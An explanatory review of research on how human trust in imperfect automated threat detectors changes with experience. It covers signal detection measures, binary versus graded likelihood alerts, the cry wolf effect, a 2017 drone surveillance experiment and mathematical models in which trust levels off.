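# Does trust in an automated aid keep rising with experience? Evidence on binary and likelihood alerts

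## How automated aids give alerts and how trust in them is measured

An automated aid examines information and recommends a judgement, such as "threat" or "no threat", while a person makes the final decision. Security staff use such aids to screen baggage and air cargo, soldiers use them to search for mines, and chemical plant operators use them to watch for faults. The aids make mistakes, and users see at least some of them. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have therefore asked how people's trust in an aid changes with experience and whether their behaviour changes too.

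X-ray screening at a subway station is a typical case. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, simulated the job with 18 graduate students. They viewed coloured X-ray images of baggage, 30% of which contained a knife, a gun, scissors or a cutter, and had nine seconds per image to decide whether the bag held a forbidden item. The detector's judgement appeared at the bottom of the screen, and a red rectangle marked any item it detected. The detector was right on 70%, 80% or 90% of the images, depending on the group, and the screen did not show which of its judgements were wrong. Each student judged 100 images with each of three kinds of display.

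### What an alert is worth

Signal detection theory, a standard way of describing decisions under uncertainty, sorts a detector's judgements into four kinds. A hit is an alert when there is a threat, and a false alarm is an alert when there is none. A miss is the absence of an alert when there is a threat, and a correct rejection is the absence of an alert when there is nothing to find. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a University of Michigan dissertation, gives an example with 100 cases, 40 of which contain a threat:

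| | Threat | No threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 32 hits | 24 false alarms | 56 |
| No alert | 8 misses | 36 correct rejections | 44 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

An operator who has just seen an alert needs to know the positive predictive value (PPV), the probability that there is a threat when the aid gives an alert. Here it is 32 / (32 + 24) = 0.57, so little more than half of the alerts are correct. The negative predictive value (NPV), the probability that there is no threat when the aid gives no alert, is higher, at 36 / (36 + 8) = 0.82. Reliability, the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct, is (32 + 36) / 100 = 0.68. It lies between the PPV and the NPV because it covers both the cases with an alert and those without.

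Developers tend to start from the other end. They ask what share of threats the detector catches (the hit rate, 32 / 40 = 0.80) and what share of harmless cases set it off (the false alarm rate, 24 / 60 = 0.40). Neither rate depends on how common threats are, but PPV does. By Bayes' theorem,

PPV = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate)),

where the base rate is the share of cases that contain a threat. With a base rate of 0.40 this gives 0.32 / 0.56, which is 0.57 again. If only one case in a hundred contained a threat, the same detector would have a PPV of 0.02.

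Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, illustrates the gap between reliability and positive predictive value (PPV) with an imaginary air cargo screener. In testing, it catches 90 of 100 threats and raises 500 false alarms over 10,000 harmless items, a false alarm rate of 0.05. Its PPV is 90 / 590, or 0.15, but its reliability is 0.95, so an aid can be right 95% of the time and still be wrong in most of its alerts. In laboratory studies, a larger share of alerts is true than in the field, because experimenters make threats far more common to fit enough of them into a session.

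These counts depend on a score that the detector computes for each case and a threshold above which the score produces an alert. The scores for threats and harmless cases overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Designers often set the threshold low to avoid misses, accepting more false alarms. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart the two sets of scores are: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. In the worked example, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09, which is close to the 1.05 for Zhou's 70% detector and well below the 2.56 for the 90% detector. Moving the threshold changes the balance between misses and false alarms but does not change d′.

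### Likelihood alerts and stated reliability

A binary alert has two states, such as "danger" and "safe". A likelihood alert has three or more graded states that show how probable a threat is on this occasion. The usual way to build one is to add a second, stricter threshold above the first. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a second threshold divides the 56 alerts in the worked example like this:

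| Alert | Hits | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Danger" | 24 | 6 | 0.80 |
| "Caution" | 8 | 18 | 0.31 |
| Both together | 32 | 24 | 0.57 |

The detector still flags the same 56 cases, finds the same 32 threats and misses the same eight, but the operator can now treat the two kinds of alert differently. An operator who cannot inspect the cases and acts on every alert makes 32 wrong decisions in 100, of which 24 are unnecessary actions and eight are missed threats. Acting only on "danger" alerts reduces the total to 22 but doubles the missed threats from eight to 16.

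If inspecting the raw information always reveals the truth, an operator who acts on "danger" alerts without inspecting them and inspects every "caution" alert makes 14 wrong decisions and 26 inspections. Inspecting all 56 alerts would leave only the eight misses but require more than twice as many inspections. The best policy depends on how harmful a missed threat would be and what else the operator could do with the time. Schuler derives a formal rule for this trade-off.

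Laboratory alarm systems follow the same pattern. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014), 44 students judged 100 containers in a simulated chemical plant while doing arithmetic. Every version of the alarm gave 68 alerts. In the binary version, these alerts had a positive predictive value (PPV, the proportion of alerts that are correct) of 0.43. Adding one threshold split them into 16 alarms with a PPV of 0.88 and 52 warnings with a PPV of 0.29. Adding a second split the warnings into 18 with a PPV of 0.50 and 34 with a PPV of 0.18.

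An aid can also grade its non-alerts. Zhou's four-state display had "Danger", "Warning", "Possible safe" and "Safe". With the 70% detector, the binary "Safe" had an NPV of 0.84, while the graded display had 35 bags labelled "Possible safe", with an NPV of 0.80, and 23 labelled "Safe", with an NPV of 0.91. "Danger" also meant different things in the two displays, so an operator who switches between them has to relearn the labels. Half of the bags labelled "Danger" held a forbidden item in the binary display, compared with nine out of 13 in the graded one.

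Stated reliability is a figure given to the operator for how often the aid is right overall. A figure such as "right 68 times in 100" describes the whole run of cases, so it cannot help anyone tell a good alert from a bad one. Experiments sometimes supply this kind of figure along with graded alerts. Zhou told participants the detector's reliability before they started, whichever display they had, and Wiczorek and colleagues disclosed the PPV of each type of alert after a practice block. Because everyone in designs like these has a general figure, a difference between displays reflects the grading, but it may not carry over to operators who have to find out for themselves how good the aid is.

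### Trust, behaviour and performance

Trust is a person's stated attitude towards the aid, usually measured as a rating on a scale. The standard definition comes from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), which describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. In most experiments, participants stand to lose only a small cash bonus, which matters when interpreting high ratings.

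Compliance is acting as the aid advises when it gives an alert, and reliance is taking no action when it gives none. Cross-checking is looking at the raw information before accepting or rejecting the aid's judgement, as when a screener studies the X-ray image herself. Compliance or reliance without cross-checking is called "blind". *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) proposed the distinction between compliance and reliance, and Meyer built a general account of warnings around it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Writers on AI advice often use "reliance" more loosely, to mean following any recommendation.

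Compliance and reliance can change separately because different errors affect them. False alarms mainly lower PPV, which matters when the aid gives an alert, and misses mainly lower NPV, which matters when it is silent. Schuler pooled earlier dual-task experiments, in which people do an aided task and another task at the same time. Blind compliance rose with PPV (a regression coefficient of 0.74) and blind reliance rose with NPV (0.89), while cross-checking fell as either value rose. The separation is not complete, however. Schuler also describes a 2007 experiment by Dixon and colleagues with two aids that were each 60% reliable. The aid that only missed threats reduced reliance, as expected, but the aid that only gave false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Frequent false alarms may lower an operator's opinion of the whole device.

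People's use of an aid may not match their trust in it for other reasons. According to Lee and See, beliefs about the aid shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust the aid but have no time to engage it, or may find that using it takes more effort than it saves. Operators' confidence in their own skill also affects whether they use the aid. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, collected cases of people who reported high trust but chose to work by hand, and of people who reported low trust but relied on a poor aid, particularly when they were busy.

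These cases do not appear to be exceptions. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both trust and dependence and found that the average correlation across people was quite low, so more trusting people do not necessarily use the aid more. Because this correlation compares different people, it doesn't show whether one person's trust and behaviour change together as the aid gets better or worse. Only measuring the same person repeatedly can show that.

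Performance also needs its own measure. In the worked example, an operator who blindly follows every alert and every silence gets 68 decisions right, the same number as the aid. One who inspects all 100 cases and reads them correctly gets 100 right, but may have no time left for anything else. Both could give the aid the same trust rating. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and argue for measuring directly whether people accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Neither a trust rating nor a simple count of how often someone agreed with the machine provides this information.

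The cry wolf effect shows why the distinction matters in practice. The term means ignoring or distrusting alerts after many false alarms, so it covers both a behaviour and an attitude. Wiczorek and colleagues note that operators tend to respond slowly to alarms, or not at all, when PPV falls below 0.5. Cazares recounts that air traffic controllers in Los Angeles switched off an audible alert after a false alarm in 2006, and two days later two aircraft narrowly missed each other on the ground. Cazares also describes a warship off Bahrain in 1987, where somebody had silenced a radar alarm before an attack that killed 37 sailors, reportedly because the beeping was a nuisance. Annoyance can therefore lead people to disable an alarm even when they don't doubt its accuracy.

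A low PPV does not always lead people to ignore alerts, either. Schuler reviews a 2014 series of studies by Manzey and colleagues, also set in a simulated chemical plant, with PPVs from 0.10 to 0.90. When participants could not verify the alarms, they left many of the low-PPV ones unanswered. When the experimenters let them check the raw information, they ignored far fewer, even though the alarms were just as unreliable.

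Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the aid is. Lee and See call trust that exceeds what the system can do overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. A fall in trust may therefore be an improvement if a detector is wrong on a third of its judgements. Calibration is hard to establish because a rating of 68 on a 100-point trust scale does not mean that the person expects the aid to be right 68% of the time, and one overall rating cannot match both a positive predictive value of 0.57 and a negative predictive value of 0.82. Researchers can more reliably test whether trust moves in the right direction, or whether people trust a better aid more than a worse one.

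### Following trust over time

*Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a guide to the methods in use, sorts them into self-report, behavioural and physiological measures. Researchers who study trust as an attitude mostly use self-report, which for a long time usually meant one questionnaire at the end of the session. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, liken this to a snapshot. Two operators might both rate the aid at 60 when they finish, although one's rating has risen from 40 and the other's has fallen from 80. A forecast for the next day based only on the final rating would be wrong for at least one of them. Zhou's participants filled in a trust questionnaire once after each display, so their answers can show which display they preferred but not how they came to prefer it.

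If participants also rate their trust at the start, researchers can calculate the net change but can't tell when it happened. A rise from 40 to 60 could be steady, or it could all happen in the first ten trials. Yang and colleagues measured trust after every trial. Their 75 participants did 40 trials of a picture memory task with an aid, and after each one they marked a line running from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely". The researchers converted each mark to a number from 0 to 100 and subtracted the one before, which gave 39 changes per person, each tied to a known success or failure. Asking this often interrupts the work, though, and may make people think about trust more than they otherwise would.

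Repeated ratings show changes in trust that a single final rating would miss. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction (2021)* collected ratings at successive road intersections and found that trust first rose, then dropped sharply once people had seen the automation fail, and then recovered, usually by less than it had first gained. Starting levels differed widely from person to person. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics (2024)* examined such differences with 130 participants and a threat detector that was 62% to 70% reliable. It assumed that people fall into distinct types according to how their trust changes over time. Averaging can hide these types, because the average can look flat when trust is rising in half the group and falling in the other half.

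Summary figures also hide how trust changed over time. *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation* (Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2017) found that the mean of all the ratings may represent the whole experience better than a final questionnaire. However, a rise from 30 to 70 and a fall from 70 to 30 can have the same mean. Methods for measuring behaviour are even less settled. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites recent reviews that found no agreed way to measure, over repeated use, whether people follow an aid when they should.

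Trust ratings collected throughout a session can show whether trust keeps rising through the last block of trials, changes early and then levels off at a high or low value, or declines, with late ratings below early ones. Session length matters because trust that is still changing after 40 trials might level off by the hundredth.

If people simply learn an aid's reliability from its record, their trust should level off. After ten trials with a 68% reliable detector, an estimate based purely on its record has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. After 100 trials the error is about five points, and one more success or failure hardly changes the estimate. Yang and colleagues (2021) list stabilisation as a regular property of the average person's trust when the automation stays the same. If trust kept rising long after the record had become clear, the rise would need some other explanation,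 such as growing familiarity or growing skill in using the aid. A decline might only mean that people expected too much at the start, in which case it should slow as their expectations approach the aid's actual reliability.

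## The 2017 drone surveillance experiment with binary and likelihood alarms

In their 2017 experiment, Yang and colleagues tracked trust through a whole session and tested how more informative alerts affect it. Participants kept four simulated drones level while searching the drones' photographs for threats, with help from a detector that was sometimes wrong. The researchers concluded that trust changes at first and eventually stabilises, and that alerts which reveal more about the detector's confidence may reduce the cry wolf effect. The evidence for the first conclusion is considerably stronger.

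The experiment came out of a two-year project shared by MIT and the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Robohub's *Building better trust between humans and machines* (2016) described it while it was still under way. Yang and Julie Shah, a professor at MIT, expected likelihood alerts to ease the cry wolf effect, help people divide their attention and improve how well person and machine performed together. Shah said that "increasing a user's trust in the system is not the right goal", since such systems will always be imperfect and people need to match their trust to them. In another experiment from the same project, on a memory task, people trusted very reliable aids too little and very unreliable ones too much, and the mismatch shrank with experience. If the same holds for drones, trust in a very reliable detector should rise before it settles, and trust in a very unreliable one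 should fall.

### The surveillance task

Participants played a soldier who had to keep the drones flying level and report any threat in the photographs they sent back. The two tasks were on separate displays, and participants could see only one at a time. Du, Huang and Yang (2019) used the same test bed in a later experiment and described it in detail in *Not all information is equal*.

Each of their trials lasted ten seconds and began on the flying display. A green circle drifted away from a crosshair in the centre of the screen, and the participant steered it back with a joystick. The program combined the joystick input with a buffeting force, made from six sine waves, and a pull like that of gravity on a slippery surface. It measured the distance between circle and crosshair 20 times a second, squared the 200 distances, averaged them and took the square root, so one large excursion raised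 the error more than several small ones. It then converted the error into a score from 0 to 10, using the spread of participants' errors in the 2017 experiment.

The search display showed four still photographs. In each trial, at most one threat appeared, always a person in one of the photographs. There were no decoys, and participants did not have to tell friend from foe. When the detector found a threat, a red "Danger" alert appeared on the flying display at the start of the trial and a synthetic voice spoke the word. When it found none, it stayed silent. Participants pressed a button to report a threat and did nothing if they thought there was none. After an alert, they could report a threat at once without checking, which is blind compliance, or press another button to switch to the photographs and check.

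Every switch took half a second, to imitate a computer's loading time. Anyone who looked at the photographs and then went back to flying lost one second in ten to switching, plus the time spent looking, while the circle kept drifting.

Du and colleagues awarded up to ten points per trial for flying and up to five for the search. A wrong search decision earned nothing, and correctly reporting no threat earned five points. A correct report of a threat earned

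5 − 5 × t / 10

points, where t is the number of seconds before the report. They chose these payments after a pilot study, so that what a person could gain on one job would roughly equal what the person gave up on the other.

The scoring makes cross-checking much more worthwhile in some situations than in others. Du and colleagues used detectors that were 74% and 90% reliable. Suppose that a blind report takes one second, that a report after looking takes three seconds, and that looking always reveals the truth. The average search scores would then be:

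| Detector's judgement | Probability that it is correct | Points without looking | Points after looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, 74% reliable detector | 0.54 | 2.44 | 4.19 |
| Alert, 90% reliable detector | 0.78 | 3.50 | 3.83 |
| Silence, 74% reliable detector | 0.92 | 4.62 | 4.88 |
| Silence, 90% reliable detector | 0.97 | 4.84 | 4.95 |

Before subtracting the points lost in flying, checking the photographs gains about 1.75 points after an alert from the worse detector and a third of a point or less in the other three rows. A participant who checks after an alert may therefore be responding sensibly to the scoring, whatever her attitude to the detector. Some participants also told Du and colleagues that flying was rather dull and that they preferred looking at the photographs even when it was not worthwhile. The checking rate in this test bed is therefore a poor substitute for asking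 people how much they trust the detector.

### The 2017 version

Participants in the 2017 experiment were 24 years old on average. They practised flying for 30 trials and then did both jobs together for eight more, during which the researchers showed them examples of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. The main session had 100 trials and took about an hour, with a five-minute break in the middle. The researchers paid participants $10, plus up to $5 for good performance. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, later reanalysed the ratings of the 39 participants who had received binary alerts.

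The detector's reliability was 70%, 80% or 90%, so a participant would see about 30, 20 or 10 errors in 100 trials. If participants were divided evenly among the three levels, the binary group had 13 people at each, which is few for comparing the levels. The small groups are less of a problem for tracking how trust changed over time, because each person gave 100 ratings.

The 2019 version differs in several ways that affect how its trust ratings compare with the earlier ones:

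| | Yang and colleagues, 2017 | Du and colleagues, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 39 with binary alerts, and others with likelihood alerts | 60, all with binary alerts |
| Trials | 100, with a break halfway | 100, in two blocks of 50 |
| Reliability | 70%, 80% or 90% | 74% in one block and 90% in the other |
| Trust ratings | After every trial | After every fifth trial |
| What varied besides reliability | Alert format | Kind of stated reliability |

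Du and colleagues also told participants to base each rating on all the trials so far, not only the latest five. This encourages smooth ratings, because someone who follows the instruction should hardly react to a single error late in a block. Their detector's reliability also changed halfway through, so no participant rated it more than ten times at the same reliability. The 2017 data are much better suited to showing when trust stops changing.

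Participants in the 2017 experiment rated the detector's reliability, their trust in it and their own confidence after every trial, making 300 judgements in an hour. Someone who has just estimated how often the detector is right may give a similar figure for trust. The trust ratings could therefore follow the detector's success rate more closely, and stabilise more smoothly, than the attitudes of an operator who isn't asked for ratings.

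### Trust of entirety

Yang and colleagues introduced the term "trust of entirety" for a person's trust across their whole experience with an aid. They compared ways of calculating it from the repeated ratings and chose the average area under the trust curve rather than a final questionnaire. The curve plots the ratings against trial number, and dividing the area beneath it by the length of the session gives the person's average trust.

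Suppose someone gives five ratings of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 30, which average 50. If the detector failed on the last trial, a researcher who measured trust only at the end would record 30, even though trust had been rising until then. The average depends slightly on how one draws the curve. Treating each rating as a bar of equal width gives 50, whereas joining the points with straight lines gives 53.75, because the first and last ratings then count half as much as the others. Over 100 trials the choice makes little difference.

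When a questionnaire is given at the end of the session, the last trial alone could cause some of the difference in scores between groups using different detectors. If errors are spread randomly through the session, three in ten people with a 70% reliable detector will answer the questionnaire straight after an error, compared with one in ten people with a 90% reliable detector. Averaging 100 ratings almost eliminates the last trial's influence.

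The conclusion that the average is the better measure follows partly from the definition of trust of entirety, which is trust over the whole session. A measure that uses the whole session has an advantage in capturing it. The average may be worse for other purposes, because it gives the first trial, when the participant has hardly seen the detector work, as much weight as the hundredth. In the example, the fall from 70 to 30 might be a brief reaction to one error or the start of a lasting loss of trust, and the average is 50 either way. An employer who wants to know whether an operator will use the aid tomorrow needs the recent ratings, preferably several.

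### A model in which trust levels off

Yang and colleagues also built a model of how trust of entirety changes as a person keeps using an aid. Guo and Yang describe it as a first-order linear time-invariant system. Engineers commonly use such systems to model things that approach a steady level, such as the temperature of an oven after someone turns it on. "First-order" means that the next value depends only on the present value and the new input. "Linear" means that the model multiplies each of these by a weight and adds the results. "Time-invariant" means that the weights stay the same from the first trial to the last.

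A closely related equation shows why trust levels off in such a system. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, set out a model that Gao and Lee published in 2006:

T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n − 1) + s × B(n) + ε(n).

Here T(n) is trust after trial n, B(n) is the person's belief about what the automation can do, and ε(n) is random variation. The weight s, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the new trust comes from the current belief and how much carries over from the trial before. If B stays constant and the random variation is left out, then the gap between trust and B shrinks by the same proportion on every trial:

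T(n) − B = (1 − s)ⁿ × (T(0) − B).

In an invented example, B is 70 and s is 0.1. One person starts with a trust of 40 and another with 90.

| Trial | Starts at 40 | Starts at 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 59.5 | 77.0 |
| 20 | 66.4 | 72.4 |
| 50 | 69.8 | 70.1 |
| 100 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

The person who starts at 40 gains almost 20 points in the first ten trials and only a fifth of a point in the last 50. In this model, trust can keep growing only if B keeps growing, which could happen if the aid improved or the person kept discovering strengths in it. Under the same equation, the person who starts at 90 loses trust quickly at first, then slowly, and ends at the same level as the person who starts at 40.

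Yang and colleagues concluded that trust "evolves and eventually stabilizes", without saying that it always rises first. For people whose trust grows, their experiment supports growth that levels off rather than continuing indefinitely. Guo and Yang's analysis suggests that most of the 39 participants in the binary group began with a favourable view of the detector. People who start with high trust have less room to gain it, and for some of these participants trust may have stabilised after falling.

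Another complication is that the model describes trust of entirety, which the researchers prefer to measure as an average. A running average tends to settle down even if the individual ratings keep changing. Each new rating changes it by the difference between that rating and the old average, divided by the number of ratings so far. A rating 30 points below the average lowers it by three points on the tenth trial but by only 0.3 on the hundredth. If someone's trust stood at 70 for 90 trials and then dropped to 50 for the last ten, the average would end at 68, and a graph of it would look almost flat.

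Steady growth in trust would still show in the running average. If trust rose in a straight line from 30 to 70 over the session, the running average would rise in a straight line from 30 to about 50. A running average that levels off is therefore good evidence against continuous growth, but it might not show a late loss of trust. Ruling that out requires looking at the individual ratings.

### The ratings of individual participants

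Guo and Yang plotted all 100 ratings for each of the 39 people with binary alerts. Most people's trust varied at the start and then stabilised as they completed more trials. This is the more direct evidence because the pattern appears in individual people's ratings, so averaging cannot have produced it.

The plots also suggest that each error affects trust less as experience accumulates. In an equation with fixed weights, an error on trial 95 lowers trust as much as the same error on trial 5 would from the same starting point, so ratings would keep fluctuating around their final level as long as the detector kept making mistakes. Guo and Yang used a different model, in which each success or failure counts for less as experience accumulates. Its predictions missed the actual ratings by about seven points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10 and 14 points for two older models that update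 trust by a linear rule. Guo and Yang say their model does better because it allows a first failure to reduce trust sharply while a later one hardly matters, and because it never predicts a value outside the scale.

Participants' early ratings showed much of how they differed from one another. When Guo and Yang fitted their model to a person's first ten ratings, its average error for the rest of the session was 7.2 points. Using the first 40 ratings reduced the error only to 6.8. The model also received one new rating every ten trials in both cases, so the comparison doesn't prove that trust had settled by the tenth trial, but large later changes would have made the extra 30 ratings more useful.

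Not everyone's trust settled in this way. Four of the 39 participants, whom Guo and Yang call "disbelievers", reported very low trust almost throughout. Other participants' ratings fluctuated widely across the session, and these people are called "oscillators". The rest, called Bayesian decision makers, adjusted their trust to the detector's performance and then stabilised. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* also sorted its participants into three types, so such differences are probably not peculiar to one small group.

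The disbelievers can make the group's average misleading. If 35 people had settled at 70 and four had stayed at zero, the average would be 63, although nobody had settled there. The disbelievers' ratings were also stable, but not because they had learned how good the detector was. Reporting almost no trust in a detector that is right at least 70% of the time is bad calibration, however stable the rating. A flat line at the end of the session can therefore come from learning or from a refusal to learn, and only its level and earlier course can help distinguish the two.

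All these ratings come from one sitting. Guo and Yang list the relatively short duration of the 100 trials as a limitation, and their model also assumes that the aid's ability stays constant. At ten seconds a trial, participants spent less than 17 minutes working with the detector. The experiment can't show whether an operator who uses the same detector every day for a year would become more attached to it or more tired of it.

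### Reactions to hits, errors and likelihood alerts

Likelihood alerts might prevent the cry wolf effect by making false alarms look less like mistakes. If a binary alarm signals "Danger" and there is no threat, the detector looks plainly wrong. If it had instead signalled that a threat was possible but not very likely, the operator would have had reason to expect roughly that outcome, and so less reason to lose trust in the detector.

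Yang and colleagues tested this by comparing momentary changes in trust (changes from one rating to the next) and concluded that greater transparency "may mitigate" the effect. The result warrants that cautious wording. In its favour, the researchers had announced the direction they expected while the experiment was still running, so they did not choose the explanation afterwards to fit the data. Du and colleagues also cite the 2017 experiment among several in which operators trusted higher-likelihood alerts more and depended on them more. People evidently noticed the grades and took them seriously, as the proposed mechanism requires.

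The evidence on the general pattern of reactions is firmer. Yang and colleagues (2021) list the drone experiment among those in which trust rose after the automation succeeded and fell after it failed. Guo and Yang found that a failure changed trust more than a success did for most of the people with binary alerts. However, they treated false alarms and misses as the same event, so their analysis cannot show which damaged trust more. That distinction is essential to the cry wolf effect, which concerns only false alarms. Operators who have lost trust because of misses need a different remedy, since grading the alerts doesn't help them detect threats that trigger no alert.

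The finding about momentary trust makes it more plausible that people given likelihood alerts would keep responding to them, but only measuring their responses could confirm this.

A difference in momentary reactions also doesn't establish a difference in the long-run trend, because small differences in how people react to each alert could add up or cancel out. Du and colleagues' less reliable detector gave 11 false alarms and 13 hits in 50 trials, or 22 and 26 in 100. Suppose each false alarm lowered trust by one point less with likelihood alerts than with binary alerts. If nothing else changed, trust would end the session 22 points higher. But a hit may also raise trust less after a low-confidence alert than after a high-confidence one. If each hit raised trust by 0.85 points less than with binary alerts, the 26 hits would cancel the gain. Participants would then react less strongly to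 the detector's mistakes and successes, but trust would end at about the same level.

In Gao and Lee's equation, a new alert format could affect trust in several ways. It could raise B, the level that trust approaches, if people came to believe that the detector was more capable. It could increase s, so that trust reached the same level sooner, or it could only reduce the fluctuations along the way. Distinguishing these effects would require plotting the ratings separately for people with binary and likelihood alerts, at the same detector reliability, and comparing how fast trust changed in the early and late trials and where it ended. Guo and Yang's individual curves don't allow this comparison because all 39 people had binary alerts. Yang and colleagues' conclusion about transparency concerns momentary changes in trust, so the experiment supports a possible effect of likelihood alerts on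 how people react to false alarms but leaves open whether they alter the trust trend.

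## How trust changes after each success or failure of the aid

Trust changes slightly after each success or failure of the aid, and these changes add up to a trend. If one failure took away as much trust as three successes added, trust in an aid that is right three times in four would stay roughly level, while trust in a better aid would rise and trust in a worse one would fall. The memory experiment by Yang and colleagues (2021) produced figures close to these.

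### What one success or failure does

The 75 participants first looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. They then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, a task meant to make the memory test harder. In each of the 40 trials that followed, they saw one of the earlier pictures beside a new one and chose the one they remembered. The new picture resembled either the picture beside it or another of the earlier pictures. The aid then recommended the left or the right picture, the participant made a final choice, and the screen showed whether that choice was correct. The aid was right in 70%, 80% or 90% of trials, depending on the group. Participants knew that the aid was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

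Because participants answered both before and after the advice, the researchers could separate the aid's performance from the person's:

| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
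| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |

Participants hardly ever changed their answer against the aid's advice, so the table leaves out the two remaining combinations.

When participants were right both times, their trust fell 3.7 points after the aid failed and rose 1.2 points after it succeeded. When they were wrong both times, it fell 4.2 points after a failure and rose 1.6 after a success. Failures had about three times the effect of successes. Earlier experiments found the same imbalance, but their participants saw only one or two failures per session, so surprise might have explained it. Failures were more common in the memory experiment, where the least reliable aid failed 12 times in 40 trials.

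At these average rates, with trust falling by 3.7 after a failure and rising by 1.2 after a success, the changes cancel out when the aid is right in 3.7 / (3.7 + 1.2), or 76%, of trials. The other pair of figures gives 72%. Final trust was higher for more reliable aids, averaging 57 for the 70% aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how much trust changed after each trial. They concluded that people trusted the 70% aid least because they had seen more failures, not because they reacted more strongly to each one.

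### Outcome bias and the contrast effect

People show outcome bias when they judge a decision more harshly because it turned out badly. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two patients whom a diagnostic system wrongly rates at very low risk of colon cancer. One insists on an examination anyway, and doctors remove the growths in time. The other can't afford the examination and develops cancer. The system made the same error in both cases, but the patient who fell ill would probably lose more trust in it.

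In the experiment, participants who had chosen the right picture before receiving wrong advice lost 5.0 points of trust if their final answer was wrong and 3.7 if it was right. After correct advice, trust rose by 1.9 points if the final answer was right and 1.6 if it was wrong, but this difference was not significant.

The outcome may not be the only reason for the 1.3-point gap after failures. With two pictures to choose from, a participant who was right at first could end up wrong only by switching to the aid's choice. Participants probably switched more often when they trusted the aid, so they had more trust to lose. They may also have resented the aid for leading them away from a correct answer.

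The contrast effect here means that people judge the aid against their own performance. Suppose a doctor diagnoses skin cancer in one of two patients and a decision system diagnoses it in both. If experts confirm both diagnoses, the system looks more impressive in the case the doctor missed. In the memory experiment, correct advice that led to a correct final answer raised trust by 1.9 points when the participant had first been wrong, but by only 1.2 points when the participant had first been right. Wrong advice that led to a wrong final answer lowered trust by 5.0 points when the participant had first been right and by 4.2 points when the participant had first been wrong, though the difference between these two drops was only marginally significant (p = 0.07).

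If the effect holds for other tasks, two operators could watch the same aid perform identically and come to trust it differently. Each success would raise the more skilled operator's trust less, because she would have got most of those cases right herself.

### A model that counts successes and failures

Average changes can't describe a long session by themselves, because a steady gain of one or two points per success would eventually carry trust past the top of the scale. In Guo and Yang's model, changes shrink as experience accumulates. Trust after each trial follows a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. Predicted trust is the mean of the distribution:

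predicted trust = α / (α + β).

The numbers α and β are running totals of a person's good and bad experience with the aid. Each success adds a weight S to α, and each failure adds a weight F to β. The starting values of α and β represent the person's opinion of the aid before the first trial.

As an illustration, let S be 1 and F be 2, so that a failure counts twice as much as a success. One person starts with α = 5 and β = 5, a trust of 0.50, and another starts with α = 8 and β = 2, a trust of 0.80. After ten trials with an 80% reliable aid, which should bring eight successes and two failures, the first person has α = 13 and β = 9, so trust is 13 / 22, or 0.59. Over a longer session, predicted trust changes like this:

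| Trials | 80% reliable, starts at 0.50 | 80% reliable, starts at 0.80 | 60% reliable, starts at 0.50 | 60% reliable, starts at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Limit | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The limit depends only on the weights and on the aid's reliability, r:

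limit = r × S / (r × S + (1 − r) × F).

This formula doesn't include the starting values because the evidence eventually outweighs them. They still determine whether trust rises or falls, as in Gao and Lee's equation. Trust in the same 80% reliable aid rises for a person who starts at 0.50 and falls for one who starts at 0.80.

The changes shrink because each new event is added to a larger total. For the person who starts with 5 and 5, a failure on the first trial would lower trust by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. After 100 trials with the 80% reliable aid, one more failure would lower it by 1.0. Over the same trials, the effect of a success would shrink from 4.5 points to 0.3.

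Trust takes longer to level off when a person holds the initial opinion more firmly. Someone who starts with α = 50 and β = 50 also has a trust of 0.50, but the first trials hardly change it because these totals are so large. With the 80% reliable aid, this person's trust is 0.52 after ten trials, 0.56 after 50 and 0.59 after 100. It is still rising at that point, although its limit is the same 0.67. Trust can therefore rise for a whole session even in a model in which it always levels off.

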